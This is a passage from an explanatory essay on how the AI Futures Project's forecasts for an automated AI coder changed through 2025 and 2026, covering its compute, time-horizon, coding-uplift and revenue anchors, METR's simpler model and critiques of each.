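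The 5% limit can still affect when the AC arrives. One reader suggested that AIs might be able to automate coding in 2031 but cost too much to use until 2035. A member of the project replied that the AC would then arrive in 2035, and that the AIs of 2031 would be a very expensive imitation of one.

### From effective compute to a threshold

The model measures progress in *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it:

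E = C × S

Effective compute, E, is the compute used to train the best model, C, multiplied by software efficiency, S. If a company trains with ten times as much compute as today, and its methods get a hundred times as much out of each unit, its effective compute is 1,000 times today's. E is also the compute that someone using today's methods would need to train an equally good model. The project estimates that effective compute grew 10,000-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released 29 months apart. That is about 45-fold a year.

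METR's data give a time horizon for each release date. The AI Futures Model converts each date into an amount of effective compute by calculating how effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone. It then extends the trend of time horizons against effective compute. The advantage is that a slowdown in chip supply automatically delays the next doubling of the time horizon, and AI help with research brings it forward.

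The extrapolation ends at the time horizon an AC would need. Lifland's median estimate is 125 years of working time on METR's scale, up from the ten years he gave for a superhuman coder in April. The increase adds only about five months to the forecast on an accelerating trend.

One reader thought the requirement was too high because METR tests most models with a simple, general set of tools. An AI might build itself better tools, such as automatic checks that catch its errors early, long before it could do the whole job without them. The project replied that METR has since tried other setups and is more confident that it is getting good performance out of the models, but agreed that the concern was valid and that lowering the requirement a bit would be reasonable.

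The model uses the horizon trend only to estimate the effective compute needed for an AC. It then calculates AI's help with research directly from effective compute.

### How partial automation speeds up research

The model divides coding into many small tasks. The share that AIs can do follows an S-shaped curve:

automated share = 1.05 ÷ (1 + e^(−v × (log E − log M)))

M is the effective compute at the middle of the curve, and v is its steepness. The forecasters choose both so that the share is 100% at the effective compute needed for an AC and today's share matches their estimate of *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. Their median estimate is that having today's AIs is like having 1.8 times as many engineers. The 1.05 lets the curve reach 100%, which an ordinary S-curve only approaches.

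For each task, the model adds up the labour of the people working on it and the output of the AIs assigned to it. If G is the total for one task, then:

coding labour = (average of G^−2)^(−1/2)

The negative exponent makes the slowest tasks dominate the average. If AIs do half of the tasks ten times faster and nothing else changes, coding labour rises by only 40%, because the other half is as slow as before. If the engineers then move to the tasks that AIs can't do, coding labour reaches 2.8 times its old level. Making the AIs infinitely fast at their half would barely raise it further.

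The model takes the square root of the uplift in the number of engineers to get the coding speedup, because a hundred engineers don't finish a project a hundred times sooner than one. An uplift of 1.8 makes coding 1.34 times faster, and a hundredfold uplift makes it ten times faster.

Faster coding only helps research if there is compute to run the experiments. The model combines the two:

experiments = (α × K^−0.155 + (1 − α) × W^−0.155)^(−1/0.155)

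Here W is the speed of coding, α is the weight of compute, and K is experiment compute raised to the power of 0.65, so doubling experiment compute multiplies K by about 1.6. Neither input can fully replace the other. Even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only by a finite factor, which the forecasters put between 2 and 201 (90% interval).

Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by research taste. The model sets a median researcher's taste at 1 and that of someone in the top 0.1% at 3.7. AIs replace the researchers whose taste is worse than theirs, so they raise the company's average slowly at first. Research effort then drives software efficiency:

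growth of S = S^(1−β) × research effort

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Lifland's median is about 0.3, which means that every time software efficiency doubles, the company needs 24% more research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. The new S raises effective compute, AIs can do more of the coding tasks, and the calculation repeats.

### One run with Lifland's median values

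Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Lifland's 125 years is 250,000 working hours, which is 19 doublings longer. His median for the current doubling time is 5.5 months, and each doubling takes 8% less progress than the one before. By a rough calculation from these published values, the 19 doublings would take 55 months at the present pace of progress, ending in June 2030. Effective compute grows 45-fold a year at that pace, so an AC would need tens of millions of times as much as Opus 4.5.

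At the start of the run, AIs can do about a third of coding tasks. Coding is 1.34 times faster than it would be without them, but experiments still need compute, so software research is only about 1.1 times faster.

Halfway through, in early 2028 at the present pace, the 80% horizon is about 31 hours. AIs can do nearly 80% of coding tasks, which is like having ten times as many engineers and makes coding about three times faster. Software research is about 1.5 times faster than with humans alone. These figures are slightly too high because they ignore the time AIs need for the tasks they have automated. At the halfway point of the April model, the research multiplier was 3.06 as coded and 1.87 as Lifland had intended.

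The second half covers 13 of the 19 doublings, the last of which takes a little over a month. Coding automation therefore seems to arrive suddenly after several years of unremarkable growth in horizons. Most of the acceleration comes from the assumption that doublings get easier, and AI's help with research contributes much less. Even if coding became ten times faster, software research would only be about twice as fast with the same number of chips.

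Lifland's median in the simulation is late 2030, a few months later than the June 2030 from the rough calculation. This suggests that AI's help with research doesn't quite make up for ideas getting harder to find and slower growth in compute and staff.

Lifland's median is mid-2032, later than the model's, with an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085. He had added time to the April forecast to allow for unknown mistakes and was glad he had, so he added time again, though less this time, because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also thinks a shortage of training data could delay progress, and the model doesn't represent data separately.

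Kokotajlo's inputs give a median of about 2029, which he kept as his own. He widened the distribution in both directions, with a 9% chance of very rapid change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there is still no AGI in 2050. Intuitively, he felt that an AC could not be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the last five. However, he mostly deferred to the model. He did not trust it much, but he trusted it more than any other single method. He worried about relying on METR's trend, partly because METR might stop being able to measure it by 2027, and would have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift if there had been enough data.

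The forecasters also have a rule of thumb that a trend may last about as long as it already has. METR's trend starts in 2019, so the rule would support extending it to about 2031. Both of the model's medians fall within that range, but much of Lifland's distribution falls outside it. The project acknowledges that the model becomes less trustworthy the further ahead it forecasts.

### Why the date moved by three to five years

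The comparison with the April model uses the superhuman coder because that was the old milestone. With Lifland's median inputs, the old time-horizon method gave January 2027 if doublings got easier and September 2028 if they didn't. The new model gives December 2031. The project focuses on the five-year delay from January 2027 because doublings also get easier in the new model's central case. It divides the delay as follows.

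| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Updated inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | about 1 year |

The first change adds diminishing returns to research, which the April model left out, and reduces the speedups before full automation, partly by fixing the interpolation bug.

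Only 0.6 years of the delay comes from new measurements, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's April inputs implied. The project notes that Opus 4.5 had done better on the 50% horizon, which is not part of this comparison. As with Lifland's May revision, the rest of the delay comes from the model's structure and from revised judgements.

Part of the delay was already public before the new model came out. In its reply to titotal, the AI Futures Project reported that fixing the problems titotal and Peter Johnson had found moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. That 27-month shift is nearly half of the five years between the two models' medians.

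The new simulation still gives a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old method's median date.

### The comparison in the newspapers

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the team had pushed its prediction from 2027 into the 2030s. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, for example, reported that AI would learn to code autonomously "in the 2030s, rather than 2027" and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. It also quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario.

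The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) described three problems with the articles. They compared the old *most likely year* with the new model's output at *median* inputs, which would tend to be later even if nobody had changed their mind. Some also implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, though by default the site showed results from Lifland's inputs.

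The project also published a record of both men's median forecasts for AGI, which it defined as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (AI 2027 published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
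| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. These are large changes, but neither forecaster's median was 2027 at publication in April 2025. Lifland's was already in the 2030s, and by January 2026 it was back where it had been in mid-2024, before METR's trend and the first timelines model led him to move it earlier. Kokotajlo had held a 2027 median since the end of 2022 but gave it up two months before publication.

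The team shares some of the blame. It conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. Its announcement also began with the 3-to-5-year difference between the two models, although neither forecaster had simply adopted the old model's forecast. Lifland's final median for a superhuman coder was 2030 in April, and his median for an AC is now mid-2032, a shift of about two years. The true change is about a year larger, because the AC is the easier milestone. Under the AI Futures Project's announcement, Kokotajlo told a reader who thought the shift was from 2027 to 2031 that his own was more like 2027 to 2029.

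### METR's simpler model

The new model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, published an alternative with eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He had written a summary of the AI Futures Model and found it very complex. He admired the attempt to represent so much detail, but thought complexity makes a model harder to understand and more sensitive to its assumptions.

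His main objection was to one parameter, the *doubling difficulty growth factor*, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Kwa found that changing it could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. The later date is for a factor of 1, meaning every doubling takes the same amount of progress. The rough calculation with Lifland's inputs gives the following dates for different values.

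| Each doubling takes | Months at the present pace | Date |
|---|---|---|
| the same amount of progress | 105 | August 2034 |
| 4% less | 75 | February 2032 |
| 8% less (Lifland's median) | 55 | June 2030 |
| 12% less | 42 | May 2029 |
| 20% less | 27 | February 2028 |

The early dates agree with Kwa's. His latest date is 15 years later than the one in the table, mainly because the AI Futures Model assumes that growth in compute and research staff slows over time, so a run that hasn't finished by the early 2030s progresses much more slowly after that. The size of the effect depends on the other inputs. Kokotajlo reported that switching to a plain exponential delayed his AC date by five years, to 2034, or only to 2030 if he also used the recent doubling time of about four months. A reader who made the same switch on the project's website got 2042.

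Kwa thought that time horizons were too poorly defined to settle the value of this parameter, so his model doesn't use them. It follows the share of all AI research work that AIs can do, f, with two equations:

growth of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ( v × (log(C × S) − log H) )

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and S is software efficiency as before. H is the effective compute at which AIs can do half of the work, and σ is the S-shaped function from METR's time-horizon curve. In the model, AIs do their share of the tasks so fast that they never cause delays, and people move to the remaining tasks. Each remaining task gets twice as many people if AIs can do half of the work, and a hundred times as many if they can do 99%.

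The exponent α keeps 99% automation from speeding up research a hundredfold. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.2, so research becomes only about 2.6 times faster if compute stays the same. The AI Futures Model gives a similar speedup for very fast coding, also because experiments need chips.

Kwa chose the inputs by looking at other timelines models and asking around. He assumed that AIs could do 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026, that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Raising the automated share from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

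At the middle of these ranges, reaching 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute as in January 2026. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year at first, and at that rate the increase would take between five and six years. The simulation's median is 2032, somewhat later than this estimate, because ideas get harder to find and compute growth slows.

Kwa was deliberately cautious in assuming that growth in capability doesn't accelerate on its own, that AIs never do quite all of the work, and that people can't make up for a slow task by doing more of another. He also left out research taste as a separate skill, and any feedback into research from AI's effect on the wider economy. However, he let compute substitute for labour more easily than the AI Futures Model does, which favours faster progress and implies that unlimited compute would give unlimited progress. Lifland told him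 this was implausible, and Kwa replied that the ratio of labour to compute changes too little in the years that matter for it to affect the result much.

The result is less sensitive to its inputs than the AI Futures Model's. Only β and the speed at which extra capability turns into automation matter much, and Kwa found that both would have to take pessimistic values to delay 99% automation beyond 2036. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

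That conclusion is too strong for this model. Kwa built it in about 15 hours, and its inputs partly come from the models it is supposed to check, including a compute forecast that approximates the AI Futures Project's after 2030. He also couldn't test it on earlier years, because AI did so little research before 2025. The agreement between the two models does show that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require accelerating time horizons. Kwa's milestone differs from the AC, though. It is broader because it covers research as well as coding, but it requires AI to do only 99% of the work, which leaves some for people.

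One of the AI Futures Model's makers replied that Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040, and doubted that measuring uplift would give tighter estimates than time horizons. Kwa agreed that he was less certain than his model implied, but thought that uplift already counted against the late dates. If AIs could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and about 37% a year later, automation is spreading quickly. If it continued at that rate, AIs would do 95% of the work when METR's horizon reached 14 years, well short of Lifland's 125. They would reach 95% before 2045.

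Kwa's argument identifies a real tension in the AI Futures Model. Setting the growth factor to 1 puts the AC further away, so the automation curve must be flatter to reach it, which may not fit how fast automation has been spreading. But nobody had measured either of his two percentages. If AIs could already do 30% of the work at the start of 2025, automation would be spreading less than half as fast as his figures imply. The project replied that there was too little evidence about current uplift or its trend to say.

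The two sides agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better basis by the end of 2026. The project moved partway towards Kwa's position in August by adding a version of the model based on uplift. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes the uplift needed for an AC as much less uncertain than the time horizon needed.

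## Anchoring the forecast on coding uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast twice in the eight months after it published the December 2025 model. The model uses a measured trend, called an *anchor*, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) would require. The December version used METR's time horizon as its anchor. The April 2026 revision kept that anchor but changed its inputs, and the August revision added two more anchors.

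### The April inputs

In April, Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues had switched to METR's new set of tasks, added three newly measured models (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6), and shortened their estimates of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thinks an AC needs from three years of working time to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

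By a rough calculation, the shorter doubling time brought the forecast forward much more than the lower requirement did. If the time horizon starts at Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes in November 2025 and each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, reaching three working years takes 13.7 doublings. These take 47 months at the old doubling time, ending in October 2029, and 34 months at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one working year removes only the last and shortest 1.6 doublings, which saves two more months and moves the date to July 2028. The 8% is Lifland's figure, but the October 2029 and July 2028 dates match Kokotajlo's published medians.

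About 13 of the 15 months come from shortening the doubling time, a change that rests only partly on data. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave three reasons for it: METR's new trend was steeper than its old one, the newest models had stayed on the fast trend of 2024 onwards, and they had analysed the existing data further. Only the second reason is new information about AI. The first comes from METR measuring many of the same models on different tasks. The cut in the required horizon is pure judgement based on one model, and it had little effect only because the trend accelerates. With a trend that did not accelerate, it would have brought the forecast forward by six months.

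For Lifland, the same calculation gives 45 months instead of 55. That accounts for ten months of his shift of about a year and a half. The rest probably came from the new AI models' measured horizons and his adjustments to the forecasting model's output.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also mentioned softer evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue (the last month's revenue times twelve) of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Researchers at AI companies were also still predicting early automation, in public and in private. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave these predictions little weight, but reasoned that if nobody inside the companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then.

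Ryan Greenblatt, who is not part of the project, revised his views in the same direction. He wrote for Redwood Research that Opus 4.5 had performed well above his expectations and that Opus 4.6 had then exceeded his raised expectations. He was reacting to the same models and METR chart, so his change of mind supports the project's interpretation but adds no new evidence. On reflection, he put his date for the AC close to Lifland's.

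### Replacing the horizon with a speedup

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues told a reader that a solid trend in how much AI speeds up coding would be significantly better evidence than METR's time-horizon trend. By August they were describing two weaknesses of the time-horizon anchor as huge: the unknown required horizon and the dispute over how fast the trend accelerates.

Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, expressed as a speedup instead of an equivalent number of engineers. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* sets out a simple version with three inputs. It assumes that the part of the speedup that AI contributes, uplift minus one, grows exponentially:

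months = D × log₂( (uplift at the AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1) )

D is the time it takes for uplift minus one to double. Kokotajlo's median values are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the AC, and five months for D. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from mid-August 2026, that puts the AC in May 2028. Engineers should be working three times as fast in January 2027 as they would without AI, five times as fast in June and nine times as fast in November.

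If the gain doubles every 3.5 months, the wait falls to 15 months and the AC arrives in November 2027. If it doubles every eight months, the wait is 34 months and the AC arrives in June 2029. The table repeats the calculation for other starting values, always assuming an uplift of 20 at the AC.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling in 3.5 months | In 5 months | In 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | January 2031 |
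| 1.75 | December 2027 | July 2028 | September 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 2.5 | September 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 |

The choice of end point affects the forecast date much less than it did with time horizons. In its median case, the full AI Futures Model has an uplift of 32 at the AC. The forecasters chose slightly lower values for the simple version because it leaves out the fact that AIs can be less efficient than people at a coding task and still complete it. Using 32 adds three and a half months to Kokotajlo's date, and using 100 adds a year. By comparison, the time horizons that Lifland and Jurkovic required in 2025 were 29 months apart on a plain trend.

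The starting point of the extrapolation is uncertain because nobody has measured uplift inside an AI company, whereas METR can measure a model's time horizon, at least until its tasks run out. Plausible values of uplift run from about 1.2 to 4, so the gain (uplift minus 1) is anywhere from 0.2 to 3, a range of nearly four doublings, or 20 months at Kokotajlo's rate. The new anchor has therefore moved much of the uncertainty from the end of the extrapolation to its start. This is progress, because a good study could reduce uncertainty about current uplift, whereas no study could determine which time horizon an AC needs.

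In the December model, an AI only as good as the company's engineers makes them 20 or 32 times faster because they move to the tasks that AIs can't do. When AIs can do 99% of the tasks very quickly and the whole staff works on the last 1%, the company has the equivalent of about 1,000 times as many engineers, which counts as a speedup of 32. The AC's arrival date then depends on when AIs can do the last few tasks.

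One reader argued to the AI Futures Project that evidence that AIs can work without human coders should count for far more than any speedup, because a company without programmers might still produce nothing, however much faster AI makes a programmer. An author replied that the transition will be continuous, with AIs taking on more of the work until they do all of it, so uplift is a fair proxy for how close they are to that point. The reader wasn't fully persuaded, and pointed out that a programmer who hands an AI a planned component is doing something different from a manager who asks for a result, so the best coders might pass 32x uplift before any manager is ready to go to the AI first, or managers might be ready well before then.

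The reply depends on the model's assumption that its automation curve reaches 100%. If the curve only approached 100%, people would always have to do some important tasks, so uplift could keep rising without the AC ever arriving. The forecasters think it is unrealistic that some tasks would never be automated. That is reasonable in the long run, but today's uplift provides almost no information about how long the final tasks will take to automate.

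In the full model, the uplift anchor fixes the shape of this curve. Today's uplift sets one parameter, and uplift's current growth rate sets the other, in place of a required horizon. The forecasters then use the curve to find the effective compute at which AIs can do everything. Near that point, uplift grows faster than exponentially. For Kokotajlo, the full version gives a median of October 2027, seven months earlier than the simple version does.

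The August update also fixed an approximation that had made the forecast dates too early. The model had treated current progress as if people alone produced it, which made each unit of effective compute look more productive than it is. The error was negligible when AI contributed very little, but the forecasters think that is no longer true.

### How much faster engineers work today

Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as something like a lower bound. The figure comes from a trial that METR (2026) began in August 2025, in which it paid 57 experienced open-source developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for it, and they recorded how long it took. Ten of them had been in METR's first trial, in early 2025, when AI made tasks take 19% longer. This time AI cut task time by 18% for those ten (an uplift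 of 1.22) and by 4% for the newcomers (an uplift of 1.04). Both intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

METR thinks these numbers are too low because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were left out of the trial. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. Of those METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. A pay cut from $150 an hour probably made this selection problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

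This bias has limits, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the withheld tasks would take up a fifth of the developers' working time without AI, that AI does them ten times faster, and that it speeds up everything else by 10%. The overall uplift is then 1.34. To reach 2, the withheld tasks would have to fill half of their working time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) found something similar with a different method, starting from an overall speedup of 6% and getting to about 20% with deliberately high values. So METR's trial does not support an uplift of 2 for open-source developers in late 2025. Engineers at AI companies in August 2026 had much better models, and the trial did not measure how much those sped them up.

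For coding uplift, the forecasters relied on surveys of Anthropic's staff. In September 2025, heavy users of Claude Code reported a median uplift of 1.25x from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a geometric mean of about 4x. A comment under *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a figure in between, a mean of 2.52x for Claude Opus 4.6 from 16 employees whose answers ranged from 1.3x to 8x.

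The gain rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, or 3.6 doublings of about two months each. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. On that trend, an equally capable model would have appeared about a year after Sonnet 4.5. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both sense that uplift is growing more slowly.

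Each step of this is shaky. The surveys report a median, a mean and a geometric mean from different groups of people. The adjustment for trend uses Anthropic's capability index, and Anthropic cautions that most of the index's benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score has wide error bars. Anthropic's estimates of the speedup in capability growth range from 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on where its analysts split the data.

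It is also unclear what the 4 means. Greenblatt discussed this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. One reading is that AI increases the staff's output as much as if they all thought, wrote and held meetings four times as fast. Another is that the work they did last week would have taken four times as long without AI. The second number can be far higher than the first, because people now do many tasks that would take too long to be worth doing by hand. Greenblatt thought the first reading very unlikely. If he came to believe it, his median forecast for the AC would drop from four years away to about 1.3 years.

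His own low-confidence guess was 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering. If 1.75 is right for April, the gain tripled instead of growing twelvefold, and it doubled about every eight months over the same trend-adjusted year. The right-hand column of the table shows this case, which puts the AC in mid-2029.

Anthropic's account of the survey makes the looser reading more likely. It estimated that doubling the overall pace of its progress would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it observed. Greenblatt calculated that employees who really worked 5.3 times as fast would be enough, after raising the speedup to the power of 0.55 (since experiments also need compute) and counting software as two thirds of progress. By his understanding, it would take a speedup of about 8x in the AI Futures Model. Either Anthropic has a very different model of research, or its staff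 weren't reporting the kind of speedup that the forecasters want to extrapolate.

The project responds that a constant exaggeration doesn't affect the trend. If employees always report three times the true gain above 1, a reported 4 is really a 2, and the gain has still grown twelvefold. This is correct, and 2 is also Kokotajlo's starting value. But the exaggeration has probably grown. As AI improves, people use it for more work of little value, and find it harder to imagine doing the same week's work without it. Developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about as much. When Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed.

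Kwa (2026) avoided self-reports altogether. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and treated research output as a product of code and everything else:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which he set at one half. If AI helps only with code, output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.8. The result barely changes if coding and other work are hard to substitute for each other. In that case researchers would have moved their time out of coding, so an eightfold rise in code means that AI sped up coding by even more than eight times, and the time it freed went into other work. Across most of the plausible range the answer stays within 3% of 2.8.

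The quality of the code matters more. If AI helps less with high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes 1.8 times as many lines for the same function, it falls to about 2, though the 1.8 is a central estimate from only ten developers in METR's first trial. Kwa settled on 2.5 and noted that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His figure is for a researcher's whole output, of which coding is about half, so it implies a coding uplift well above Kokotajlo's 2. Under Kwa's formula, an uplift of 2 in coding alone would multiply a researcher's output by only 1.4.

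His method also gives a way to check the growth rate. Merged code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By Kwa's formula, researchers' output was 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8 times its old level. The gain over that level doubled every 3.6 months across the six months, almost exactly the project's adjusted survey figure. It doubled every 2.3 months over the first three months, then slowed to a rate that would double it in eight. The arrival of Mythos Preview inside Anthropic in February probably explains the jump in the first quarter. With so few quarters of data, the estimate depends on which ones are included.

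An uplift of 2 is a sensible middle value between the results of METR's trial and Anthropic's survey. There is much less evidence for the five-month doubling time, and the whole forecast wait is proportional to it.

### Revenue as a measure of capability

The other new anchor is the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. The forecasters fit an exponential curve relating that revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's measure that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. So far, each 15-point rise in ECI has come with about a tenfold rise in revenue. They then guess how much a company would be earning when it has just built an AC, and use the curve to find the corresponding ECI.

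The best model's ECI has been rising by about 15 points a year. If that trend continued, revenue would grow tenfold every year, as Anthropic's had for several years. The forecasters expect growth to slow soon and use a median of five- to sevenfold a year, at which rate each tenfold increase takes 14 to 17 months. A tenfold disagreement about the revenue of a company with an AC therefore moves the forecast date by more than a year. The time-horizon anchor has the same weakness, because its date also depends on an uncertain endpoint.

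The forecasters tied revenue to capability instead of to the calendar so that the forecast date would change if data centre construction slowed or AI sped up research. They acknowledge that this leaves out other reasons revenue could grow, such as companies using more of their chips to serve customers or charging higher margins.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project gave revenue extrapolation only a little weight. Frontier AI revenue was then about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, and a straight extrapolation reached $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The forecasters objected that revenue trends change all the time. By April the trend had changed, and extending the recent lines implied $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI by the end of 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues found the Anthropic figure hard to imagine, because the company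 had less compute than OpenAI and would have to take chips away from research or raise its margins a great deal.

Readers of the August update trusted revenue least of the three. A company can sell much more AI without getting closer to AI that works without human coders, and one reader suspected that much of 2026's revenue came from pilot projects and supplier-financed deals. Another pointed out that revenue could also understate progress, since competition between several good models could hold it down however capable they became. Revenue's clear advantage over uplift is that companies already count it.

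### Agreement among the three anchors

Each forecaster weights the three anchors, and the model mixes the anchors' distributions in those proportions. All the authors give uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo gives it 49.9%, according to a reader who quoted the project's website. The project says that time horizons are easier to measure, but that uplift has a clearer end point and has grown more like a plain exponential. The table gives the final medians for the AC, including those of Brendan Halstead, the third author, who was publishing his own forecast for the first time.

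| | April 2026 median | August 2026 median | 80% interval in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | none | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

Kokotajlo was struck that his three anchors gave basically the same date. He said he had guessed the parameters without working out the results beforehand, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. He found further support in the pace of AI 2027. If the world moves at 75% of the scenario's speed, the AC comes in mid-2027, and at 60% it comes in early 2028. His final forecast is slightly more confident than the model's and one month earlier.

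The agreement between the three anchors is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three feed the same model with the same projections of compute and research staff. An error in those projections would move all three dates together. The anchors also rely on data from the same few months. The models of early 2026 raised time horizons, staff survey results and coding revenue at the same time, and if that was a one-time jump, all three dates are too early.

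The inputs are also guesses, and defensible inputs to the uplift model alone give dates from 2027 to 2031. The other two anchors are no tighter. Methods this flexible may agree because they are right, or because the same person chose the inputs with a rough date in mind. The authors acknowledge the second possibility, saying that they tried not to look at results while setting parameters but may have been unconsciously biased, and that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before choosing his uplift values. The time-horizon anchor had also moved recently. With December's inputs, it gave Kokotajlo late 2029, two years after the date his uplift values now produce.

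The forecast also depends on who makes it, as it did in 2025. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are 26 months apart, although they use the same model and have talked about the question for years. Part of this gap comes from the extra time Lifland adds for flaws in the model. A stronger test would be to have different people set the inputs for each anchor without seeing one another's dates.

A mixture of three similar distributions is about as wide as each of them, so the model doesn't become more confident when the three agree. Kokotajlo added that confidence by hand. Halstead instead thought his version of the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035, and he cut these figures to 60% and 80%. One of his reasons was that AIs might improve more slowly at judging what is true, or at doing what people want, than in technical skill, which would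 hold uplift back.

### As fast as is technically feasible

The August update made all these dates conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, for example with no government stepping in to slow it down. The forecasters admitted that they had not been clear about this before. Their supplementary material had implied that they allowed for such slowdowns, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some of them had been assuming that there would be none.

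Kokotajlo's November 2027 is therefore not his median for when an AC will exist. To get that median, readers have to add their own estimate of how likely a deliberate slowdown is and how long it would last, which can only make the date later. The difference is large for someone who gives a two-year pause an even chance of starting before the AC arrives. The condition also limits comparisons with earlier forecasts. April 2025's model had a similar condition, but the forecasters' final estimates added time for geopolitics and the economy, and the medians of December and April 2026 may mix conditional estimates with ones that include such delays.

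The condition also makes the forecast harder to score. If companies pause training for safety reasons and no AC has appeared by 2030, the forecasters can fairly say that their condition failed, and it may be hard to tell how much of the delay the pause caused. The intermediate predictions are easier to check, since an engineer's speedup in January or June 2027 will be known, or at least debated, well before 2030.

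## Re-estimating from a reported acceleration in November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. Mainly because of that estimate, the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward on 10 November, less than three months after its August forecast.

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 people there. Their main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

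METR's main conclusion is a judgement based on more than the index. Most of the staff who worked on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The 1.9 figure depends on models that the public can't use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased models finished training between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which left out the newest models, had put the acceleration at 1.7. Zvi notes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that there was one jump with Mythos and no other change of pace.

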